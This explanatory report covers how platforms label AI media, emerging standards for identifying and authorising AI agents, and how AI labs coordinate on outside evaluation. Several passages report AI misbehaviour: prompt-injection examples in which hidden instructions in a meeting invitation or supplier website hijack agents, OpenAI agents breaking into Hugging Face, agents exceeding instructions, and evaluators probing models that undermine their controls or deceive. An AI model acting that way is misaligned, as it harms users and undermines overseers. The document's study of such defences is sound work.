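A single clip can't show how often a platform fails, but larger tests had similar results. The same month, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported on 516 posts containing AI images and videos across Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best with images, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own tools.

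Andy Parsons, who leads content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read the credentials but sometimes use them only internally, without showing them to viewers.

Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images (14%) and was the only one of the five platforms that had not improved since October. Labelling also depended on the device used for the upload.

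The news industry's standards body, IPTC, reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything that came from OpenAI, so the files they failed to label must have come from Google or Meta. Part of the problem seems to be that Meta wasn't adding Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai site. The OpenAI result is encouraging because it shows that three platforms could already recognise one developer's marks reliably.

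These audits probably overstate how often platforms label AI media. The testers used tools from three large companies that had promised to mark their output, but someone who wants to deceive can choose a tool that adds no mark or remove the mark before posting.

Since the March audit, YouTube has begun labelling videos with significant AI use even when the creator doesn't disclose it. EMARKETER's *YouTube’s automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust* reports that the labels appear above the description on long videos and over the picture on short ones. This makes them much easier to see, since viewers no longer have to open the description to find them.

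In August 2026, Indicator reported that it had found watermark detectors for six of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of the detectors.

### What does each party gain by going first?

A camera maker can sell signing to customers who need to prove that their pictures are real. A news agency could require signed photos from its own staff and check them itself, whatever the platforms do, much as companies bought fax machines to connect their own offices. An editing company such as Adobe can offer the same customers a record of their work.

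AI developers can add a mark cheaply, and doing so helps them answer regulators who worry about deepfakes. Several promised the Biden administration they would develop marking systems. The main risk is losing customers who want to hide their use of AI, but that risk shrinks if competitors mark their output too.

Platforms have the weakest reason to go first. Viewers and the people deepfakes imitate get most of the benefit, and few users are likely to choose a platform for its labels. The platform has to build and maintain the checks, handle complaints about wrong labels, and perhaps accept less engagement with labelled posts. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, told Indicator that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms".

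The evidence on engagement is mixed. *Platform AI labeling in 2026*, by the advertising company Billo, cites experiments at Copenhagen Business School in which emotional posts labelled as AI-generated drew about 46 points less emotional engagement than identical posts labelled as human-made. Ordinary posts aren't labelled as human-made, so the experiments may exaggerate how much engagement a platform loses by adding AI labels. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge also points to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that media is AI-generated.

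*Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), an experiment with 105 students, suggests that platforms can use more detailed labels without reducing engagement. This is consistent with the Copenhagen result, because adding detail to a label is different from telling people for the first time that an AI made the picture. A platform that has already decided to use labels may lose little by making them informative.

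Wrong labels are a more visible problem. Influencer Marketing Hub describes brands whose real product photographs received Meta's "AI info" label because the files still carried metadata from earlier edits in Adobe's tools. A photographer then has a reason to delete the metadata before uploading. YouTube's rules create a similar incentive, because creators can dispute an automatic label unless Content Credentials confirm that AI made the whole video. A creator who wants to avoid a permanent label is therefore better off uploading the file without its credentials.

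Platforms control which images they host, but they can't reject pictures without credentials the way Chrome rejects website certificates missing from public logs, because most authentic photos still have none. A platform can label the files that carry marks, but this gives other platforms no reason to do the same.

### How do viewers read the labels?

Labels can work when people see them. Research by Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage, cited by The Washington Post, found that labelling content as AI-generated effectively informed people that it was fake.

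Few viewers seem to look beyond the label on AI media. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that over 29 days in October 2024, users saw the "AI info" label on more than 360 million pieces of Facebook content and interacted with it on nearly 6 million, or under 2%. The share of viewers who interacted with it was probably much lower, since many people may have seen each piece. A detailed record that viewers must click to open will therefore reach few of them, and the label's wording matters most.

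Patchy labelling could also make unmarked fakes look more credible, if viewers assume that platforms label everything AI-generated. Suppose a feed has 1,000 pictures, of which 100 come from AI. If 9% of the AI pictures carry a label, 91 of the 991 unlabelled pictures come from AI, or 9.2%. That is close to the original 10%, so a missing label should barely change a viewer's opinion. If platforms labelled 90% of the AI pictures, only 10 of the 910 unlabelled pictures would come from AI, or 1.1%. A missing label would then be reassuring on average, but those ten pictures would probably include most of the deliberate fakes. The studies above didn't settle how many viewers draw the wrong conclusion from a missing label.

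Viewers can also become too suspicious. Bandara describes a "potential dystopia" in which people must mistrust every photo and video until someone proves it real. Signed photos from cameras would help more here than labels on AI images, but far fewer devices produce signed photos.

### What do the new laws require?

The EU AI Act's marking and labelling rules took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that developers of generative AI systems must mark images, video, audio and text in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Organisations that use AI must visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of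 worldwide turnover.

These duties cover little of what happens after a file leaves the generator. IP STARS points out that the developer's mark doesn't have to be visible to people. A private person who posts a deepfake for non-professional reasons doesn't have to label it. Platforms that only distribute other people's content have no duties under these rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) says these platforms are "strongly encouraged" to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, although other EU laws may require more of them. In the illustrative case, if platforms changed nothing, perfect marking would raise the share of files with a visible mark from 9% to 15%.

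A voluntary code of practice gives developers a way to comply with the Act. According to IPTC, signatories add signed metadata and an invisible watermark. They also keep a file's existing metadata where feasible when their AI systems transform it, and they offer the public a free way to check for their marks. At present, a fact-checker may have to try each company's detector. By 2 February 2027, signatories must have a shared method that directs the fact-checker to the right one.

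Companies that sign early get a modest reward from the European Commission, which lists them publicly and promises more predictable enforcement and less paperwork. According to the Commission, 103 organisations had signed the part for developers by 18 November 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney and xAI were not on the list. They must still comply with the law, but they have to show by other means that they do.

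The *California AI Transparency Act*, as amended by the 2025 bill AB 853, extends beyond AI developers to online platforms and device makers. It began to apply to developers on 2 August 2026. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must detect provenance data that follows widely adopted standards. They must also make information about whether AI generated or altered the content "conspicuously available", as The Washington Post reported. A platform counts as large if it has more than 2 million monthly users, according to Digital Policy Alert. Requirements for camera and phone makers begin in 2028.

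A California Legislature floor analysis shows that late amendments removed several requirements for platforms and device makers, which left these duties narrower than the bill's sponsors first proposed. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*.

California widened the law again on 30 September 2026 with SB 1000, which took effect immediately. The developer duties had covered only generative AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users, but now cover any that are publicly accessible in the state (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). This brings in smaller tools, which someone making a fake might otherwise have preferred because they left no mark.

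Anthropic's decision to watermark text is the clearest sign that the European rules have changed behaviour. The company announced that it, alongside several other developers, was acting to comply with the AI Act, and that future Claude models would include a statistical mark in their choice of words. Critics worried that watermarking would make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts and that the drafters had set a threshold of about 150 words, as Uuk reports.

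Other changes are harder to credit to the laws. Google added Content Credentials more consistently between October 2025 and March 2026, and YouTube's more visible labels also came before the August deadline. Both changes may have been preparation for the rules or responses to bad publicity. Google and Meta signed the European code but warned that too many labels could confuse or overwhelm people, according to Massin and PPC Land. Their concern is reasonable, though a platform could avoid much of the clutter by combining several marks into one label.

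Indicator's March audit came before either law applied, so a new audit in 2027 could test whether platforms behave differently once California requires them to look for marks. If the rule led platforms to recognise 90% of signed files and label all those they recognised, the illustrative 9% would rise to 54%, even with no increase in signing.

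## Who will go first in identifying AI agents and recording what they do?

Provenance marks help people judge what an AI has made, but AI agents also take actions, such as changing a database or buying a flight. Methods for identifying agents, limiting their authority and recording their actions have spread much more slowly than the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to call tools.

An MCP connection is useful as soon as it is built. If a company writes an MCP server for its payroll system, its staff can ask an AI assistant about payroll the same day, even if no other company uses the protocol. Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a panel at which Anthropic's Michael Sellitto explained that developers used to build a separate connection for each model and rewrite it when they changed supplier. MCP also has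 a network effect, since the same server works with more assistants as they add support, but early adopters didn't have to wait for that to benefit.

In December 2025, about a year after MCP's release, Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported more than 10,000 active public MCP servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of the Python and TypeScript development kits. By July 2026, monthly downloads had passed 400 million, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

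Download counts are higher than the number of users because automated systems often fetch the same kit repeatedly. But agents do call at least some of these servers. Honeycomb, a software monitoring company, says in the July release post by Model Context Protocol (2026) that agents make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries.

On 9 December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the Agentic AI Foundation, with support from Google, Microsoft and others. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had already adopted MCP by then, so shared ownership can't explain its early growth, though it may reassure competitors. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* attributes that growth to MCP's openness from the start and developers' need to connect models to tools.

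### Which safety functions came with MCP?

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP's designers originally had in mind one AI application connected to a server program on the same computer. They therefore had little reason to identify strangers. MCP gained an optional authorisation method four months after its release.

The July 2026 version tightens authorisation. An agent's software must now check which login service issued an approval before using it, which closes one route for attackers. The troublesome original method of registering an agent's software still works for now, but the maintainers have formally marked it for removal. Companies can manage access for their staff through an optional extension. The maintainers say that developers spend most of their integration time on authorisation, so safety is a large part of the work of adopting a protocol that is otherwise easy to use.

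One safety function benefited from being bundled with a change developers had requested. The redesign in the new version makes servers easier to run for many users, and it also lets more servers pause and ask the user a question. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to ask for confirmation before a query deletes data.

MCP's authorisation covers only the link between the agent's software and the tool server. It doesn't pass on who gave the agent its task or what the task is, as Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. The proposals below are meant to fill parts of this gap.

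### Signing visits to websites

Websites have trouble telling which company's agent is visiting. An agent can give a false name, and agents that run on rented cloud computers may share internet addresses with unrelated customers. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, uses signatures instead:

1. The company that runs the agent publishes its public keys at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request and includes that address and an expiry time.
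3. The website, or a company that filters its traffic, fetches the keys and checks the signature.
4. The website decides whether to admit, slow down or block the agent.

Meunier and Major (2026) caution in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that a valid signature shows only that someone with a key published at that address signed the request, not that the agent is harmless or that its user authorised the visit. An operator with a bad reputation can start again at a new address. Someone who intercepts a signature that covers only the website's name can reuse it for other requests to that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours.

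Web Bot Auth is easier to start using than signed email. Many websites already block bots, so an agent can benefit as soon as one site recognises its signature and lets it in. The site also benefits from recognising even one agent, because it can admit that agent without changing how it treats anyone else.

The explainer *web-bot-auth* reports that OpenAI signs requests from its Operator agent and that Google is experimenting with signatures. Cloudflare, Amazon and the hosting company Vercel check the signatures. *Verify an AI Agent* also lists Anthropic among the companies using the system in production. These companies started before the standard was finished. On 1 September 2026, it was still a draft by Meunier and Major, though a working group of the internet's standards body had taken it up.

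### Cloudflare and payment companies as gatekeepers

Cloudflare filters traffic for many websites, so it can check bots' signatures for all of them without the owners having to do anything. Crawlbase, which sells tools for collecting web data, notes that Cloudflare added Web Bot Auth to its programme for verified bots on 1 July 2025. On the same day, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default and opened a trial that lets websites charge them. It's hard to charge a bot without knowing who runs it, so Cloudflare had a commercial reason to promote identification.

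Payment companies could refuse purchases by agents that can't show their authority to spend. Google and OpenAI have each introduced a protocol that lets agents shop for their users. A rule like this would be only a partial mandate, as the card companies' HTTPS rule for merchants was, because it wouldn't cover agents that read email or edit code without buying anything.

### Permission for one task only

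Identifying an agent doesn't establish what it is allowed to do. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, with a limit of $1,500. The agent passes the job to a second agent, which finds a flight for $847 and tries to charge the user's card.

Ideally, the payment service would check that the second agent is acting for this user, that the charge fits the task and the limit, and that the user hasn't cancelled. Current systems can identify the agent and enforce some spending limits. But the agent's login token doesn't show how authority passed from the user to the second agent, and there is no standard way to withdraw that authority during the task.

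Narrow permissions could also stop some attacks that nobody recognises. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains hidden instructions to email salary information to an outsider. If the user has only given the agent permission to read the calendar, a system that checks each action against that permission can block the email.

It's hard to find a single good place for that check. The email service can detect a valid login and an outside recipient, but not that the instruction came from an invitation. The agent's own software can detect this, but a second agent might send the email by another route. Reliable protection therefore requires both the agent's developer and the email service to run checks, and to agree on how to describe the permission.

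When Surapani and colleagues reviewed the existing standards on 16 August 2026, none covered the whole problem. The broadest proposal was an individual draft that no working group had adopted. OAuth 2.1, the login standard that MCP's authorisation builds on, was also still a draft.

### Labels that describe an agent

Before a company deals with an unfamiliar agent, it may want to know what the agent can do and who has tested it. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents exchange information about their identity, abilities and security needs. In *AgentFacts*, Grogan (2025) argues that companies can't rely on such descriptions if developers write them and no one else checks them.

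Grogan proposes a label for AI agents with ten categories, and outside experts would verify and sign parts of it. A bank that hires an agent for regulatory reporting might get a label signed by the developer, a compliance consultancy and a security firm. Each fact would have an expiry time because agents change. The label would be more informative than a developer's own description, but the reliability of the signatures depends on who signs, as TRUSTe's website certifications showed.

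A company could label its own agents first and use the labels with outsiders later. But any format works for internal tracking, so a company that starts this way has only a weak reason to choose the shared format.

Other groups working on the same problem include GLEIF, which oversees identity codes for companies, and the FIDO Alliance, known for its password-free login standards (McConvey, 2026, *Agents are going rogue*). If these efforts don't work together, a seller might have to support several kinds of credential.

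### Receipts from the services that agents use

Most records of what an agent did come from the agent's own software or from the company running it. A hijacked agent could leave out its worst actions, and a dishonest operator could edit the record afterwards. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that each service an agent uses should record what the agent did there. His protocol, Sello, works as follows:

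1. The agent shows the service a signed token, which contains a public encryption key belonging to the agent's owner.
2. The service carries out the request or refuses it.
3. The service writes a receipt with the time, the type of action, the result, and hashes of the request and the reply.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, and signs it with the service's own key.
5. It sends the receipt to a public log.
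6. The owner searches the log for receipts linked to the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

The agent never holds the service's key, so it can't forge a receipt even if an attacker controls it completely. In laptop tests with a simulated log, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds, and the receipt was under half a kilobyte. The tests didn't measure what a service would spend on installing and maintaining the system.

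The owner may still get an incomplete or inaccurate record. Figuera points out that the log's operator could return ten receipts when twenty exist, and all ten would pass the checks. A dishonest service could also sign a false receipt.

Receipts also become more useful as more services issue them. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests in a day, and 30 go to services that issue receipts. The owner can check those 30 actions but can't infer anything from the lack of receipts for the other 70. A hijacked agent could also use only services that don't issue receipts. An owner who mainly worries about one service, such as a bank, would benefit as soon as that bank issued them, but the bank would still need a reason to do so.

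Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero, and his answer to why any service would issue receipts is "they wouldn't". He suggests three ways to change this.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs automatically, and the organisations using them must keep records for six months. Figuera thinks receipts would spread if the European Commission or a similar body required a particular format. But the existing duties apply to the AI system and the organisation using it, which may be able to comply with its own logs. To cover an airline or a bank that only receives an agent's request, lawmakers would probably have to regulate those services directly.

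Payment systems for agents could pay only those services that issue a receipt. This looks like the strongest incentive, because a service would go unpaid the first time it failed to issue one. Figuera expects adoption to follow automatically, but the payment company would have to turn away sellers before receipts were common, and its competitors might accept those sellers. The requirement would also not affect free services.

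Services with receipts might earn a trust premium by attracting more customers or charging higher prices. This needs no mandate, but owners would first have to understand receipts and care enough to pay for them. Figuera expects this route to be slow.

### Who pays, and who benefits?

Surapani and colleagues see the same problem with detailed permissions. Companies that operate tools have to build the checks, while the benefit of accountability goes mostly to the people and organisations whose agents use the tools. The researchers compare this to the slow spread of website certificates and email authentication. They don't measure the costs, but the comparison with email is good, since most of the benefit of email authentication also went to people other than those who adopted it.

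The same reasoning explains why Web Bot Auth is ahead of receipts. A website that checks signatures gets better control over its own traffic, and the agent's developer gets access to the website. A service that issues receipts has to do the work of producing them, but the agent's owner is the one who gets the evidence.

Surapani and colleagues suggest making companies liable for harm if they fail to limit an agent's authority. They also want registration to be easy, because developers tend to bypass controls that slow them down.

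### Did companies build what Chan expected?

Chan expected companies to build tools that attract customers, such as spending limits and protocols for dealing with websites, but to do less about system-wide risks. In one of his examples, several businesses use the same company's agent to manage their inventory, and an attacker hides instructions on a supplier's website that hijack every agent that reads them. Each business sees one odd order, and only someone who combines their records can see the attack. The financial industry got comparable protections after disasters. Regulators standardised emergency trading halts after the 1987 crash, and after the 2008 crisis the US created a council to watch for system-wide financial risks.

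The products available by late 2026 mostly fit Chan's argument. MCP, Agent2Agent, the shopping protocols and Web Bot Auth all help agents interact. Sandboxes give users more control, and so does the Open Agent Safety Platform from the chipmaker Nvidia. The platform combines limits on what a running agent can do with optional hardware monitoring (Jadhav, 2026, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*).

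Records that cross company boundaries are much less developed. Surapani and colleagues analysed an imagined case in which one company's agent passes work to another's, because they found no documented example. In their analysis, neither company could match its records with the other's. This is only indirect evidence about system-wide monitoring, and companies may have private arrangements that a review of published work would miss. Chan's argument also partly described what companies were already doing, so it deserves less credit than a pure forecast would.

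His argument doesn't distinguish between two kinds of identification, though. Companies have built the kind that helps a website decide which agents to admit. The kind that traces an action back to a responsible person would do more for accountability, but it is still mostly missing. On Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform, for example, Surapani and colleagues found that they could trace every action to the role the agent ran under, but not to the person who requested it.

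Chan also warns that a company's interests can differ from its users' even on basic controls. For example, the company might set default spending limits too high or hide the undo function for some actions. He thinks governments should watch for such problems. For now, he sees a clear need for them to act only where agents must present official identity documents, which governments have to help verify.

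### What is NIST doing?

The US approach relies on voluntary standards. By February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had launched the Agent Standards Initiative, which covers agent security, identity and authorisation. The centre planned listening sessions in education, healthcare and finance to learn what was holding back adoption. According to Digital Watch, the centre's acting director, Austin Marin, suggested that hospitals might be avoiding agents because they can't reliably test how the agents handle personal data.

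NIST also published a concept paper on agent identity that month. The law firm Pillsbury explains that it may lead to a demonstration of how existing login and access standards can work for agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. NIST has continued with a series of posts, including *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

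A demonstration could lower costs by giving companies a tested design to copy, but it wouldn't give a service any reason to issue receipts. Pillsbury notes that NIST's voluntary frameworks often influence regulators and purchasing rules, which could later give services a reason to do so. The government isn't yet in a good position to lead as a buyer. In August 2026, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing agents' identity (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

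### Privacy and power

Identifying agents can also expose the people who use them. If a key belongs to one person, websites can recognise that person's agent wherever it goes. Meunier and Major advise developers to use keys that represent a company or a role instead. This works well for an assistant with millions of users, because websites can learn little about any one of them from its signature. This approach doesn't help much if someone runs a personal agent at home.

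Meunier and Major also reply that signing is voluntary, and that an agent whose operator wants anonymity should not use their protocol. That is less reassuring if large gatekeepers start blocking unsigned agents. The draft says that a missing signature is not evidence of bad intent, but it lets each website decide how to treat unsigned agents.

Tracing actions to a responsible person raises harder privacy problems. Surapani and colleagues point out that a full record may contain medical or legal details about people who never used the agent. Cryptographic methods could let an agent prove that a legitimate person authorised an action without naming that person, but there is no standard way to do this across a chain of agents. Sello encrypts its receipts, but the public part shows which service issued each one, and anyone who obtains the agent's token can find all the receipts linked to it.

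Another objection is that identification will favour large developers. Crawlbase, whose business depends on automated access to websites, warns that the web is splitting into a "signed lane and an unsigned lane". The concern is reasonable, despite the company's interest in the outcome.

Under Meunier and Major's scheme, any developer can create a signing key and publish it without anyone's permission, which is much cheaper than buying a dedicated block of internet addresses. But websites don't have to admit every agent with a valid signature, so a new developer that signs from the first day could still wait a long time for Cloudflare or a large shop to recognise its agent.

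Chan describes how a gatekeeper could abuse this position, for example by secretly exempting some agents from blocking or letting them make more requests. The temptation is greater if the gatekeeper also develops agents or gets paid by companies that do. He had seen no evidence of this favouritism when he wrote, but recommends that consumer protection agencies test for it. Gatekeepers could make those tests easier by publishing their criteria for admitting agents and giving reasons when they refuse one.

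## Can competing AI labs be brought to adopt shared checks together?

A website that identifies AI agents benefits even if no other website identifies them. Many checks on AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, are less useful to a lab that adopts them alone. A lab that shares its accident reports or lets in outside assessors takes on the burden immediately, while much of the benefit may go to its rivals or depend on their doing the same.

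Suppose five labs are considering a shared check. Each gives up 3 to adopt it, and each adopter adds 1 to the benefit. Sometimes only adopters benefit, as with a private pool of accident reports. Sometimes every lab does, as when better testing reduces the risk of a disaster that would hurt the whole industry. The table shows one lab's net gain or loss.

| Other labs that adopt | Only adopters benefit: adopt | Only adopters benefit: stay out | Everyone benefits: adopt | Everyone benefits: stay out |
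|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If only adopters benefit from the checks, the labs face a stag hunt. A lab that adopts them alone loses 2, but if five labs adopt them together, each gains 2 and none would then want to leave.

If the benefits reach every lab, including those that don't adopt, five adopters again gain 2 each, but a lab that stays out while the other four adopt gains 4. A lab gives up 3 by adopting and gets only 1 back, so it does better by staying out whatever the others do. If all five reason this way, none of them adopts and they all gain nothing.

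### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

A conditional pledge commits each signer to adopt only if enough others sign. If only adopters benefit, the five labs could set the threshold at four. A signer would lose nothing if the pledge failed and gain at least 1 if it took effect. The fifth lab would then want to join, because it would gain 2 instead of 0. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a refinement in which the organiser pays each signer a small bonus if too few others sign, so even a lab that expects the pledge to fail has a reason to sign.

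A threshold of four works badly if everyone benefits, because each lab would prefer to be the one left out. Requiring all five signatures removes the incentive to stay out, since a lab that refuses cancels the agreement and gets 0 instead of 2. But it also gives every lab a veto. If adoption cost one lab 6 instead of 3, that lab would lose 1 even if all five adopted, so it would refuse. The other four would then miss out on the 1 each they could have gained without it.

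A penalty for outsiders avoids the veto. In the example, any penalty above 2 makes adopting the better choice, however many others adopt. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combined a penalty with a threshold. It could take effect only after at least eleven countries, representing two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, and it restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. AI labs have no such power over each other, and an agreement to shun a rival could break competition law. Customers, insurers or governments would have to impose the penalty instead.

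### How rival websites moved on the same day

Companies that run large websites once had a similar fear of being the first to adopt IPv6, the newer internet protocol. In 2011, a site that added IPv6 risked losing roughly one visitor in 2,000, because some computers tried a faulty IPv6 connection first and got stuck. Those visitors could still open competing sites, so they would probably blame the site that had changed.

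The Internet Society, a nonprofit with no website business of its own, brought rival companies together. Google, Facebook, Yahoo and hundreds of others switched on IPv6 for the same 24 hours on 8 June 2011. Anyone with a faulty connection would have trouble with many popular sites at once, and could more easily guess that the problem was on their end.

The trial caused few problems, and at World IPv6 Launch on 6 June 2012 the participating sites turned IPv6 on permanently. Participating internet providers promised that at least 1% of their home customers visiting those sites would use IPv6. Some home router makers agreed to turn it on by default.

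The shared launch date dealt with the fear of losing customers, but it didn't bring rapid adoption. Fewer than 1% of Google's users connected over IPv6 at the launch, and the share took more than a decade to approach half. The shortage of IPv4 addresses and the decisions of mobile networks probably mattered more than the shared date in those later years.

The websites' promises were also easier to check than an AI lab's promise to test its unreleased models. Anyone could see from outside whether Facebook had switched on IPv6 on the agreed day, but it is hard to confirm a lab's testing without access to the lab.

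### What the labs already share

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing the labs have to a convener of their own. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 it announced an information-sharing agreement that covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

Labs have a reason to join because members receive this information. A member could still contribute little in return, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that happens. Publishing everything would help many more people but remove this reason to join.

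Public incident reporting has no such reward. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues point out in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) that the US has no standardised, compulsory channel for reporting AI failures.

American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. NASA has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the reports. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A regulator could offer AI labs similar leniency for reporting near misses, but only if it had the power to punish the labs.

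In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a pilot of shared testing with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR reported that, except where noted, the companies had withheld no other information important to its conclusions.

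As with IPv6, four rivals acted within the same few weeks under one outside organiser, so none had to be the only lab showing its weaknesses. This seems a better approach for the labs than a general promise to cooperate, because it had a start date, a common task and a published result.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside assessors used to get a model shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that this is too late. Its example is the incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to Apollo, the problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Testing a model alone also can't reveal risks that depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring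 covers every use of the model.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading lab to give outside assessors continuing access similar to an employee's. He committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started. SecureBio and Accenture were also working with the company as evaluators.

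According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the six-person METR team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal is justified.

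METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a lab can still withhold. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this assessment. The categories it had announced three weeks earlier were much narrower, so separate terms may have applied.

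Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The evidence that would best help readers judge METR's conclusions may also be the most useful to Anthropic's competitors, and embedding assessors doesn't change that. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where they have to take METR's word.

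OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. Their tasks are narrower:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would notice.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
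- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. METR sets its own priorities within that run. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring.
- Goodfire is to study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

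Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but an employee's warning about something that left no written trace may never reach the public.

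OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that.

Anthropic's arrangement has critics too. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has, and that the two are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. A financial auditor with such ties might have to step aside, but few people understand AI models well enough to assess them, and many of those people know someone at a lab.

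A lab can also choose which outsiders to give access to. In the same month as Amodei's commitment, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

### Did Anthropic's step move OpenAI?

Altman made his promise on 12 September, and Mowshowitz describes it as a response to Anthropic's. The timing and similar wording support his description, at least for the promise.

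The November agreements are harder to explain, because both labs were under the same outside pressure. Since late August, new cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions had come to light every week or two. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page agreement calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). OpenAI presented its agreements as a way of keeping to the Accord and didn't mention Altman's promise.

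Preparations may also have begun before either promise. Apollo wrote on 29 September that it had been taking steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator for a couple of months, though it didn't name a lab. Anthropic's commitment therefore seems to have influenced what OpenAI promised more clearly than what OpenAI did.

OpenAI's internal plans from August would be the best evidence of whether Anthropic influenced its decision to embed assessors. If the plans already included them, Anthropic probably affected the timing at most. Google, Meta and xAI offer a rough comparison because they signed the same Accord. If they bring in assessors on a similar schedule, the Accord becomes the more likely cause. If they don't, competition between Anthropic and OpenAI becomes more plausible, though OpenAI may also have been responding to its own incident. Competition would also be more plausible if OpenAI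 widened its assessors' access after customers or staff compared it with Anthropic's.

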